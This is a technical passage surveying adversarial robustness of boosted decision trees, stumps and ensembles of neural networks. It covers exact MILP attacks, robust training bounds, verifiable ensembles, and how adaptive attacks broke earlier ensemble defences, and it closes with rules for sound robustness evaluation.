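Finding the nearest adversarial example may be easier for typical ensembles than for the worst ones, so Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables records the outcome of each threshold test, and another marks the leaf that each tree reaches. Constraints keep these variables consistent, so a pixel that counts as below 0.3 must also count as below 0.5. A final constraint requires the ensemble to give the wrong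 answer, and the solver minimises the distance from the original input.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven kinds of classifier at telling 2s from 6s in MNIST. The boosted model had 1,000 trees and a clean error of 0.25%. Boosted trees and random forests, which are bagged trees, were the easiest to fool under all four distance measures. The comparison somewhat favours the neural network and one of the SVMs, because they could be attacked only approximately and the attacks may have missed closer adversarial examples.

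### Choosing splits with the adversary in mind

An ordinary tree-building algorithm chooses each split by how well it separates the training labels. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) (a different group from the one behind the corrupted-digit experiment) use ten points to show how this can leave a tree vulnerable to attack. A split on one feature classifies eight of the points correctly, but an adversary can push every point across its threshold. A split on another feature classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct after any allowed perturbation.

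Their method scores each split after the adversary has done its worst. Only examples within ε of the threshold matter, because the adversary can place each of them on either side. With 20 such examples there are already over a million arrangements, and the algorithm would have to search them again for every candidate split. Chen and colleagues therefore check only four:

- leave every example where it is;
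- move all the nearby examples to the left;
- move them all to the right;
- swap the nearby examples on the left with those on the right.

The lowest of the four scores can overestimate how useful a split is under attack. Suppose a split divides eight examples, four with each label. Two labelled −1 are safely to the left of the threshold, and two labelled +1 are safely to the right. Near the threshold, each side has one example of each label. In all four arrangements, most examples on the left are −1 and most on the right are +1, so the split looks useful. But the adversary can move both nearby −1 examples to the right and both nearby +1 examples to the left. Each side then has two examples of each label, so the split no longer helps to predict the label.

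The approximation still worked fairly well in practice. Chen and colleagues built it into XGBoost and measured the average distance, in the maximum norm, from a correctly classified input to its nearest adversarial example. For telling 2s from 6s in MNIST, the average distance, computed with the MILP, was 0.064 for ordinary trees and 0.315 for the robust ones, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%.

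On some tabular data, the gains were smaller and came with larger losses of accuracy. On cod-rna, a dataset about RNA sequences, the average distance rose from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training examples, the average distance rose from 0.014 to 0.022 and accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%.

The MILP ran out of time on HIGGS, so the distances there come from an approximate attack, which can overstate robustness. On MNIST 2 against 6, the same attack gave the ordinary trees an average distance of 0.168, more than twice the exact value.

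### The exact worst case for boosted stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein showed that stumps avoid the hardness result under the maximum norm. Each stump reads one coordinate, so the score F(x) is a sum of terms F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + …, where Fₖ is the total of all the stumps that read coordinate k. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε, whatever it does to the others. The worst case therefore splits into separate problems:

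min{ y F(z) : z in U(x) } = Σₖ min{ y Fₖ(zₖ) : |zₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε }

If this minimum is above zero, no perturbation in U(x) changes the prediction. Each Fₖ changes only at thresholds, so the algorithm sorts the thresholds that a perturbation can reach and updates a running total as it passes each one. For T stumps, this takes O(T log T) time per input.

For example, suppose the input is x = (0.5, 0.2), with label +1 and ε = 0.1. The ensemble has three stumps, where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise:

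- f₁ = −1 + 2[x₁ ≥ 0.45]
- f₂ = 0.5 − [x₁ ≥ 0.55]
- f₃ = 0.7 + 0.3[x₂ ≥ 0.15]

The score at x is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The adversary can move x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives three cases:

| Value of x₁ | f₁ | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to just below 0.45 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| From 0.45 to just below 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| From 0.55 to 0.6 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The lowest total for the first coordinate is −0.5. The adversary can also move x₂ below 0.15, which lowers f₃ to 0.7. The exact worst score is −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, so x is robust.

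The same calculation can find the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. It only needs to be repeated for each radius at which a perturbation can first cross another threshold, starting from the smallest radius.

### Training stumps on the robust loss

Andriushchenko and Hein also use the exact worst case for training. As in AdaBoost, the loss on an example is exp(−yF(x)), but they evaluate it at the worst point in U(x). Each new stump adds w to the score below its threshold and w + v above it, and they choose the feature, the threshold, w and v during training.

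For a fixed feature and threshold, the robust loss is convex in w and v, so any local minimum is global. At each perturbed input, the score yF(z) is a linear function of w and v. The worst-case score is the minimum of many linear functions, so it is concave. Applying a convex, decreasing loss to this concave score gives a convex function. The algorithm can therefore find the best w and v by adjusting them in turn.

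The algorithm tries thresholds just outside the range within which each training example can be perturbed. If several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, it takes the middle one. For the first section's four points on a line with ε = 0.1, every threshold between 0.55 and 0.6 has zero robust error, so the method would choose 0.575. AdaBoost's criterion does not favour this threshold over one at 0.46.

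Each new stump is the best possible addition to the existing ensemble, but the ensemble as a whole may not be optimal. With n training examples, choosing a stump takes on the order of n²T log T time per feature.

### A bound for deeper trees

Deeper trees combine several coordinates, so their worst case no longer splits up. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst case of each tree separately and add up the results:

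min{ Σₜ y fₜ(z) : z in U(x) } ≥ Σₜ min{ y fₜ(z) : z in U(x) }

If the right side is positive, x is certainly robust. Otherwise, x may or may not be robust, so counting all such inputs as errors gives an upper bound on the robust error. The time per input grows only with the total number of leaves.

For the three stumps, the bound is −1 − 0.5 + 0.7 = −0.8, which is negative, so it cannot certify x. But the first stump gives its lowest score only when x₁ is below 0.45 and the second only when x₁ is at least 0.55, so no input can produce both. The three stumps give every input a total score of at least 0.2, so no perturbation of any size can change the prediction.

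As in the example with private perturbations, taking each member's worst case separately misses the benefit of members that fail in different places.

The algorithm trains each tree by choosing splits that minimise the loss calculated from this bound. It then prunes splits where necessary, so that every new tree lowers the bound on the robust training loss. Training time grows as n², compared with n log n for XGBoost.

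The upper bound on robust error is much closer to the exact value for trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained using the bound. On MNIST 2 versus 6, ordinary trees have an exact robust error of 89.6% and a bound of 100%, while the robust trees have an exact error of 3.8% and a bound of 4.1%. For the robust trees, calculating the exact error with MILP took 2.6 minutes, and calculating the bound took a tenth of a second.

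Training stumps with both the exact robust loss and the looser summed bound shows how much the looseness affects robust error. On MNIST 2 against 6, the robust error was 9.2% with the exact loss and 9.1% with the bound. The exact loss did better on some tasks and worse on others, with differences of at most 2.2 percentage points, and took about four times as long. On these datasets, then, stumps whose failures offset one another added little. This may not hold for other kinds of classifier, because stumps can offset one another only when they use the same feature.

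### Results on two-class tasks

Andriushchenko and Hein tested their method on three medical and biological tabular datasets and five pairs of image classes. They held out 20% of the training data to choose the number of stumps or trees. When classifying 2s against 6s on MNIST with ε = 0.3, ordinary boosted stumps had a robust error of 99.9%. Robust training reduced this to about 9%, but raised the clean error from 1.7% to 3.0%.

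The next table gives results for trees of depth 4, as percentages. All the robust errors are exact values from the MILP.

| Task | ε | Clean error: ordinary | Clean error: summed bound | Robust error: ordinary | Robust error: adversarial training | Robust error: Chen and colleagues | Robust error: summed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
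| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 41.6 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90.7 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 99.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Traffic signs, 100 or roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Traffic signs, 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 14.2 | 13.8 | 31.4 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 20.9 |

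Training on the summed bound gave the lowest robust error on every task. Clean error rose on six of the eight tasks, by as much as 4.6 percentage points on diabetes, stayed the same on breast cancer, and fell by 0.4 points on telling 30 from 70 traffic signs. The diabetes result is the least impressive, because about 35% of the patients in that dataset have diabetes, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have about the same robust error as the robust trees.

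The thresholds in the MNIST models show how the robust trees work. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, the adversary can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7. Almost all the thresholds in the robust trees lie between these two values, so the adversary cannot push a black or white pixel across them. In ordinary trees, most thresholds are very close to 0 or 1, so a tiny change to a pixel can change the result of a test.

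### Adversarial training compared with optimising a bound

Kantchelian and colleagues had already tried to make boosted trees robust by adding adversarial examples to the training data. In each of 1,000 rounds, they used a fast approximate attack to change up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, selecting the changes that most harmed the current ensemble's predictions. They then trained the next tree on both the original and altered images. In total, they used more than 11 million adversarial examples.

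The resulting model had a slightly lower clean error, 0.20%, and was the hardest model to fool by changing a few pixels. But small changes spread over many pixels fooled it more easily than they fooled the ordinary boosted trees. Its robustness fell under all three other distance measures, including the maximum norm.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way boosting builds its model. All the parameters in a neural network keep adapting to new adversarial examples, but in boosting the early trees stay fixed, so trees built before the model had seen many adversarial examples remain weak points. Their method avoids this by making every tree robust from the first round.

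Another likely cause is that the training used a different kind of attack from those tests. When Andriushchenko and Hein used an attack limited by the maximum norm for both, adversarial training reduced the robust error on MNIST 2 against 6 from 89.6% to 15.1%. The mismatch could therefore explain much of the earlier failure, but not why the error was still so much higher than the 3.8% obtained with the summed bound.

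The tree counts are consistent with Chen and colleagues' explanation. The adversarially trained ensemble that did best on the held-out data for this task had only 6 trees, while the best ensemble trained on the bound had 88. Later trees evidently stopped helping under adversarial training. For the traffic signs showing 100 or roadworks, adversarial training even raised the robust error, from 6.0% to 8.4%.

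Andriushchenko and Hein's more general reason is that adversarial training reduces only a lower bound on the robust loss, whereas reducing an upper bound must eventually reduce the true loss too. For neural networks, adversarial training usually gives better results than training on a certified bound, at least when robustness is measured with attacks. For trees, the upper bound is tight and quick to compute, so adversarial training loses this advantage. Andriushchenko and Hein leave open whether a better form of adversarial training for boosting exists.

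### Ten classes and the comparison with neural networks

For tasks with more than two classes, Andriushchenko and Hein train one ensemble per class to separate it from the others. To certify an input, they show that the correct class scores higher than every wrong class throughout U(x). The difference between two classes' scores is a sum of trees, so the same bound applies.

For each dataset, the table compares their trees with the best certified neural network they included. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing. The figures for the networks are upper bounds on the robust error.

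| Dataset | ε | Trees: clean error | Trees: robust error | Best network: clean error | Best network: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.7% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 14.2% | 23.2% | 14.5% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.5% | 74.7% | 50.5% | 68.0% |

The robust errors for trees on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are exact values, which the MILP took 5.5 and 3.3 days to compute. The summed bound took less than five seconds for each dataset and gave values of 15.8% and 25.9%. Models that Chen and colleagues supplied had much higher exact robust errors, 31.2% and 65.1%. Part of this gap may come from depth, because their trees had at most 8 levels and the trees trained on the bound had up to 30.

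In 2019, simple tests on individual pixels could match many certified convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and Hein take this as a sign that the certified training of that time restricted networks too heavily. The trees still mislabel more than half of the photographs in CIFAR-10, even without an adversary. A year later, the adversarially trained networks of Rice and colleagues had a robust error of 43.2% at the same radius, although that figure comes from an attack, so it is only a lower bound.

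Trees trained on raw pixels also lack protection against changes outside the perturbation set. The traffic-sign models relied on just a few pixels, and Andriushchenko and Hein warn that shifting the image by several pixels would ruin the models' accuracy. They recommend the method mainly for tabular data.

### When the adversary has a shared budget

The exact method for stumps works only when the adversary can change each feature independently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, studied other limits, such as a cap on the sum of all the changes, where a large change to one feature leaves less room to change the others.

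They proved that finding the exact worst case is then NP-complete even for stumps, because it contains the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. For example, suppose the changes may add up to at most 0.3. Crossing one threshold requires a change of 0.2 and lowers the score by 5, while crossing either of two others requires a change of 0.15 and lowers it by 4. The best attack crosses the latter two, lowering the score by 8. Under the maximum norm with ε = 0.3, the adversary could cross all three, because the limit applies to each change separately.

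Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the budget into small steps. Their algorithm takes the features one at a time and records the lowest score the adversary can reach for each amount of the budget used. It rounds in the adversary's favour, so its certificates remain valid. On MNIST 2 against 6, it gave a robust error of at most 9.69%, compared with an exact value of 9.64%, and took about 1.2 milliseconds per image instead of 99.

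The worst case is easy to compute if the adversary may change a fixed number of features by any amount, because the adversary picks the features that lower the score the most. Wang and colleagues computed it for stumps they had trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method for the maximum norm. When the adversary could change one feature, the robust error was 26.4% on MNIST 2 against 6, 95.6% on breast cancer and 100% on diabetes. A guarantee against small changes to every feature may therefore give almost no protection against a large change to one, especially in tables with few features.

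They also extended the training method to the other limits, which gave better certified results against these adversaries than training for the maximum norm. They found it best to start with a small radius and increase it during training.

### Ensembles designed for verification

Another approach restricts the ensemble so that exact verification becomes easy. In a large-spread ensemble, the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are more than twice the perturbation radius apart. An input cannot be within the perturbation radius of two such thresholds, so the adversary can use each feature against at most one tree.

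Under the maximum norm, each tree's worst case is then independent of the others, and the summed bound is exact. The three stumps do not meet this condition, since 0.45 and 0.55 are only 0.1 apart and the radius is 0.1. Moving the second stump's threshold to 0.7 would satisfy the condition. The adversary could not affect that stump, and both the exact worst score and the summed bound would be −1 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2.

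*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced this idea for trees that each cast one vote. Large-spread ensembles were generally more robust than ordinary ones and matched their accuracy in several cases, but lost some accuracy in others. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to gradient boosting, where the attacker also has to weigh how much each tree's output changes. They proved that verification takes polynomial time under the maximum norm but remains NP-hard under other norms, for the same knapsack-like reason as with stumps, and gave an algorithm for those norms that is fast in practice. Their verification was up to a hundred times faster than existing tools on ordinary boosted trees.

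The restriction is severe at large radii. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most five trees can test it at a radius of 0.1, and at most two at a radius of 0.3. An image has hundreds of pixels to divide among the trees, but a table with eight features allows at most 40 pairings of a tree with a feature at a radius of 0.1. The 2023 paper also reports that training can slow down for large ensembles and large perturbations.

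More recent papers, such as *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), study related kinds of instability in tree ensembles.

### Tabular and security data

Boosted trees are common in fraud and malware detection, where attackers have a strong reason to look for adversarial examples. The maximum norm is often a poor model of the changes these attackers can make. A fraudster may be able to change the size of a payment freely but not the age of an account. Many features are also binary, so any change to them has size 1, and a certificate with ε = 0.3 covers no changes to them.

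The MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues can handle some of these cases when testing a finished model, but it does not help with training one. It can weight changes to each feature differently, and it can require that exactly one of several binary features equals 1, such as when they encode a choice from a list.

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the attacker when choosing every split during training. The user describes the attacker's abilities as a set of rules, and the algorithm minimises the loss under attack. On three public datasets, the resulting ensembles were accurate and almost unaffected by the attacks. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), the flexibility of these rules makes training slow, because the algorithm must run an iterative solver for each split.

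The same paper describes GROOT, a faster method by Vos and Verwer. GROOT lets the user set separate limits for each feature and scores splits by their worst-case Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are on each side. The impurity is zero if a side contains only one label and highest if both labels are equally common. In the earlier case with eight examples, the worst-case impurity is the highest possible, so GROOT correctly rates the split as worthless.

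Training efficiency has remained a concern, as the title of *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) indicates. In *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) reduced the time to build a robust tree on n training examples from the order of n² to n log n. For 60,000 examples, that is nearly 4,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors. They report the shortest running time among the provable methods compared, with robustness better than or comparable to that of earlier ones.

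Their trees minimise the robust error directly, instead of an exponential loss, and a version of AdaBoost then combines them. This brings the method close to the theory of boosting on robust error, which requires every tree to be robust on more than half of the reweighted data. On the breast cancer data, a single tree of depth 8 from Andriushchenko and Hein's method had a robust error of 8.8%, so it easily meets this condition in the first round, before any reweighting.

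## Boosted ensembles of neural networks

Boosting adversarially trained networks has so far raised robust accuracy by only a few percentage points. Neural networks take much longer to train than stumps or trees, so these ensembles usually have about five members instead of hundreds. Experiments with so few members provide little evidence about the theorems, which need many more rounds, but they do show whether several small networks can do better than one large one.

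### A robust weak learner for many classes

With two labels, a robust weak learner must have a robust error below one half on every reweighting of the data. With ten labels this is stricter than necessary, because the correct label can win a vote without a majority. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, therefore compare the correct label with one wrong label at a time. For an example (x, y), a wrong label y′ and a classifier h, their loss is

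loss(h; x, y, y′) = 1[ h(z) = y′ for some z in U(x) ] − 1[ h(z) = y for every z in U(x) ]

The loss is −1 if h is robustly right, 1 if the adversary can make h answer y′, and 0 if the adversary can produce only other wrong labels. For every weighting of the pairs (example, wrong label), the weak learner must return a classifier whose average loss is at most −γ.

Suppose a ten-class network is robust on 40% of the images, and the adversary can produce only one of the nine wrong labels on each of the others. If all pairs have equal weight, the average loss is 0.6/9 − 0.4, or about −0.33. The network meets the condition for this weighting even though it is robust on less than half of the images. Later weightings are harder because they can concentrate on the wrong labels the adversary can produce.

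Abernethy and colleagues prove that such a weak learner can be boosted into a weighted vote with zero robust error on the training sample. Their proof reduces the problem to ordinary multiclass boosting. For each classifier and training example, they form a set containing the correct label if the classifier is robustly right, and every wrong label that the adversary can make it give. Ordinary boosting then weights the classifiers so that, for each example, the sets containing the correct label have more total weight than the sets containing any one wrong label.

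The same weights work for the original classifiers. Under any perturbation, every robustly correct classifier votes for the correct label, and a wrong label gets votes only from classifiers that the adversary can push to it. If four of ten equally weighted classifiers are robustly correct, and the adversary can push at most three to any one wrong label, the correct label always wins.

Checking this condition takes a separate attack for each wrong label, or nine per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Abernethy and colleagues also give a version that counts any wrong label as a failure and needs only one attack per image. It is equivalent to condition A, so it again requires robustness on more than half of the reweighted data.

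### Adding one network at a time

The practical algorithm applies gradient boosting to a robust loss. It adds up the networks' scores for each label instead of counting their votes. Each round fits a new network and its weight to reduce the worst-case loss of the whole sum, with PGD as the attack.

Running the attack through every earlier network takes a lot of memory and time. Abernethy and colleagues therefore keep only the earlier networks' total scores on the unperturbed images, F(xᵢ), and train the next network f with weight β by solving

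minimise over β and θ: Σᵢ max{ L( F(xᵢ) + β f(z; θ), yᵢ ) : z in U(xᵢ) }

This shortcut treats the earlier networks as if the adversary could not affect them. For example, in a two-label problem where a positive total is correct, the earlier networks' total might be 3 on the clean image but −2 on a perturbed one, where the new network adds 1. The true total on the perturbed image is −1, a mistake, but the shortcut computes 3 + 1 = 4 and treats the example as nearly solved. Training then does little to make the new network correct the earlier ones' mistakes on perturbed images, which is the main purpose of boosting. The theorem does not cover boosting with this shortcut.

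Each network starts from the previous one's parameters. The step size starts large, which moves the new network away from the old one, and then falls to zero. Each round lasts twice as long as the one before, so on CIFAR-10 the five rounds take 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data.

The experiments used ResNets, a standard family of image networks numbered by how many layers they have. The single network was a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

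| Dataset | ε | One large network | Five ResNet-20s | Five ResNet-32s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 69.0% | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46.0% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 37.0% | 33.8% | 39.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 35.4% | 31.2% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 11.0% | 12.2% | 14.0% |
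| ImageNet | 16/255 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 7.1% |

The ResNet-32 ensembles did better than the single network in every row, but the ResNet-20 ensembles did worse in five of the eight rows. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, an ensemble of five ResNet-18s reached 93.8%, compared with 91.4% for a ResNet-110.

The weak-learning condition probably does not explain the gains on ImageNet. At ε = 8/255, even the larger single network is robust on only 11% of the test images, far below the 50% that condition A requires. Averaging several networks can reduce error without meeting any boosting condition.

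Abernethy and colleagues also report that boosting took a fraction of the time needed to train the single network, and that it gave higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same training time. They attribute the shorter training time to the smaller networks. They compared boosting with standard PGD training, although faster forms of adversarial training already existed, and they suggest using these faster forms to train the ensemble's members.

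The same algorithm can boost networks certified against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five ResNet-32s had a certified accuracy of 73.7% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 73% for an earlier single network. At larger radii, the ensemble was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

### Maximising the margin at every perturbation

Zhang and colleagues build their ensemble by maximising a robust version of the voting margin. With many classes, the margin at an input is the share of votes for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong label. The robust margin of a mixture Q is the smallest such value over all training examples and all their perturbations:

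robust margin of Q = min{ share of Q for yᵢ at z − share of Q for y′ at z : every i, z in U(xᵢ), y′ ≠ yᵢ }

If the smallest margin of the ensemble's vote over all training examples, allowed perturbations and wrong labels is positive, the vote has zero robust error on the training sample. Maximising this smallest margin is a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses the mixture of networks and the adversary chooses an example, a perturbation and a wrong label.

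By the minimax argument, a positive robust margin is possible exactly when, for every weighting of the adversary's choices, some classifier does slightly better than chance. "Better than chance" means giving the correct label more often than the wrong label the adversary named. For example, a classifier that gives the correct label 20% of the time and the named wrong label 15% of the time under a given weighting is good enough for that weighting. With two classes, this requirement is condition B.

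Zhang and colleagues call their framework optimal because no other boosting framework can guarantee zero robust training error under a weaker condition on the base classifiers. This optimality does not extend to accuracy on new images, and it does not guarantee that real networks meet the condition.

The condition of Abernethy and colleagues implies the weaker condition but does not follow from it, for the same reasons that condition A implies condition B but not the reverse.

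The theoretical algorithm, MRBoost, applies the multiplicative-weights method to every combination of example, perturbation and wrong label. If U(x) contains only x, it becomes AdaBoost with a different step size. After T rounds, its robust margin should be within

3 |ln( m k V )| / √T

of the best possible, where m is the number of examples, k the number of classes and V the volume of the perturbation set. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this shortfall drops below 1 only after about 650 million rounds, and margins themselves only range from −1 to 1.

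The bound also appears to need an extra assumption. The weights start out spread evenly over a continuous set, so an isolated point has no weight and never gains any. If the three perturbations in the earlier three-classifier game are isolated points, every classifier has an average error of zero, and the algorithm can keep picking the same one forever. The result is more plausible for classifiers whose mistakes always fill some volume.

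### The version for neural networks

Zhang and colleagues cannot sample from the full set of weights when the classifiers are neural networks, so their practical algorithm, MRBoost.NN, simplifies each round:

1. Start a new network, either from random parameters or from those of the previous network.
2. Draw training images with equal probability.
3. Use PGD to find one perturbation of each image that is harmful to the combined scores of all the networks so far, including the new one.
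4. Train the new network on the perturbed images, and return to step 2 until the round ends.

The final classifier averages the networks' scores. Unlike AdaBoost, which concentrates on hard images, the algorithm selects every image with equal probability. It instead changes the perturbation from round to round, because the attack has to fool the whole ensemble.

The algorithm also uses a new loss, margin cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a high probability for the correct label. The new loss adds a second term that pushes down the score of each wrong label:

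margin cross-entropy = L( f(z), y ) + L( −f(z), y′ )

where L is ordinary cross-entropy. With two classes, this is just twice the ordinary loss. With ten, it raised the robust accuracy of a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 50.95% to 51.86%.

The next table compares five-network ensembles with two larger models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under a 20-step PGD attack. Zhang and colleagues implemented the boosting method of Abernethy and colleagues without the shortcut and gave the networks in the ensemble equal weights. In both boosting methods, each new network starts from the parameters of the previous one.

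| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly as one model | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| Abernethy and colleagues, first network | 82.18% | 50.97% |
| Abernethy and colleagues, five networks | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| MRBoost.NN, first network | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| MRBoost.NN, five networks | 86.16% | 54.42% |

Adding four more networks raised the robust accuracy of MRBoost.NN by 2.5 points and its clean accuracy by 4.8 points. Its final robust accuracy is 1.1 points higher than the older method's, but it already led by almost 1 point after the first network, before any boosting. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from the new loss.

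Further tests were less conclusive. When both methods calculated the loss on the whole ensemble, the gap was 0.7 points after one network and after five. When both calculated it on the new network alone, the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.9 points, so the new loss may also make later networks more useful.

*Effect of Boosting on Adversarial Robustness* (Kareer, 2021), an undergraduate thesis at Georgia Tech supervised by Abernethy, adapted a multiclass version of AdaBoost to neural networks. It found a similar imbalance between clean and robust gains. Adding weak learners consistently raised clean accuracy but did not raise robust accuracy by much. Boosting could still help recover some of the clean accuracy that is usually lost in adversarial training.

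### Five small networks or one large one

The ResNet-152 has about 58.2 million parameters and the five ResNet-18s together have 55.9 million, so Zhang and colleagues compare models of nearly equal size. The boosted ensemble's robust accuracy is 2.1 points higher, but it used a different loss from the ResNet-152, which used ordinary cross-entropy. Boosted ensembles that also used ordinary cross-entropy reached 52.5% or 53.3%, depending on how each new network's loss was calculated, and so improved on the ResNet-152 by 0.2 or 1.0 points.

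Models of equal size can take different amounts of time to train. In round t, the attack runs through t networks, so five rounds take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of work, where one unit is the work of attacking a single ResNet-18 for a full round. Training all five networks jointly for the length of one round takes five units. Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger models would not have improved with longer training. That is plausible given robust overfitting, but the extra time could have been used to train an even larger network.

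The shortcut of Abernethy and colleagues avoids this growth in computation. Their CIFAR-10 results can be roughly compared by total number of layers. Five ResNet-20s, with 100 layers in total, did worse than the ResNet-110 at three of the four radii. Five ResNet-32s, with 160 layers, did better than the ResNet-110 at all four, by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The larger ensemble's advantage could therefore come partly from its size.

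Neither paper compares its boosted ensemble with a plain vote over five adversarially trained networks from different random starting points. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from boosting and how much from averaging. Boosting does save memory during training, because it updates only one small network at a time. But every prediction still requires running all five networks, and Abernethy and colleagues suggest training a smaller network to imitate the finished ensemble.

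### How attacks broke earlier ensembles

Many papers on ensemble defences have reported much larger gains, which disappeared under better attacks. An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed such attacks for thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all of the original papers had already included their own adaptive attacks.

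Three of the thirteen defenses were ensembles, tested on CIFAR-10. One gave each class a binary code and trained a separate network to predict each digit, so that a few wrong digits would not change the answer. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57% at ε = 0.031 and almost 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure should have raised doubts about the evaluation, because an adversary with that radius can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The step that combined the networks' outputs used logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and targeted each wrong label in turn, accuracy fell below 5%.

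Another defence added a term to the training loss that rewarded networks for disagreeing about the wrong labels. Its reported accuracy was 48% at ε = 0.01, but the attack used to measure it had stopped too early. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Restarting from several random points reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, reduced it to 0%.

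The third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD for 100 steps, which reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

These defences relied on differences between members to stop one perturbation from fooling them all. As in the experiment on corrupted digits, differences are not enough when the members do badly on their own.

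### The randomised ensemble

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proposes a defence closer to boosting, in which a second network learns to handle the adversarial examples of the first. The paper proves, for one model of the adversary, that choosing at random between two such classifiers can give a lower adversarial risk than using the first alone. The practical version trains the first network adversarially, trains the second on adversarial examples made for the first, and picks one at random for each input.

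Zhang and colleagues showed that its apparent robustness came from a weak attack. The original attack added up the two networks' scores, which have no common scale, so one network can dominate the sum. The defence, however, picks a network and uses its answer, so what matters is the probability of a wrong answer from each. Zhang and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities instead:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
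|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 79.08% |
| Adversarial examples made for the first network only | 54.60% |
| Original attack on the ensemble | 60.72% |
| Attack on averaged probabilities | 37.37% |
| A single adversarially trained network, under PGD | 45.08% |

The original attack on the whole ensemble did less damage than an attack on one of its members, so it was far from the worst case. Under the better attack, the ensemble was less robust than a single adversarially trained network of the same design. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also broke this defence, using an attack designed for randomised ensembles, and concluded that existing adaptive attacks overestimate the robustness of such ensembles.

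These failures don't contradict the theorem. It compares classifiers under the worst perturbation, whereas the second network learned from one attack on the first. Once the adversary attacks both networks, the perturbations differ from those in the second network's training data.

### What a sound test requires

The broken defences suggest several rules for testing an ensemble:

- Attack the complete ensemble, using the same rule for combining members that it uses to make predictions. If it chooses members at random, average the gradient over those choices.
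- Choose a loss that measures success. A higher loss should always mean that the ensemble is closer to a wrong answer.
- Increase the number of steps until the accuracy stops falling, and restart from several random points.
- Include attacks that work in different ways, and count an image as an error if any of them succeeds.
- Run the same attacks on a single adversarially trained network.

Counting errors image by image can greatly lower the measured robust accuracy. If two attacks each reduce an ensemble's accuracy to 70%, but the misclassified images are entirely different, its robust accuracy is at most 40%.

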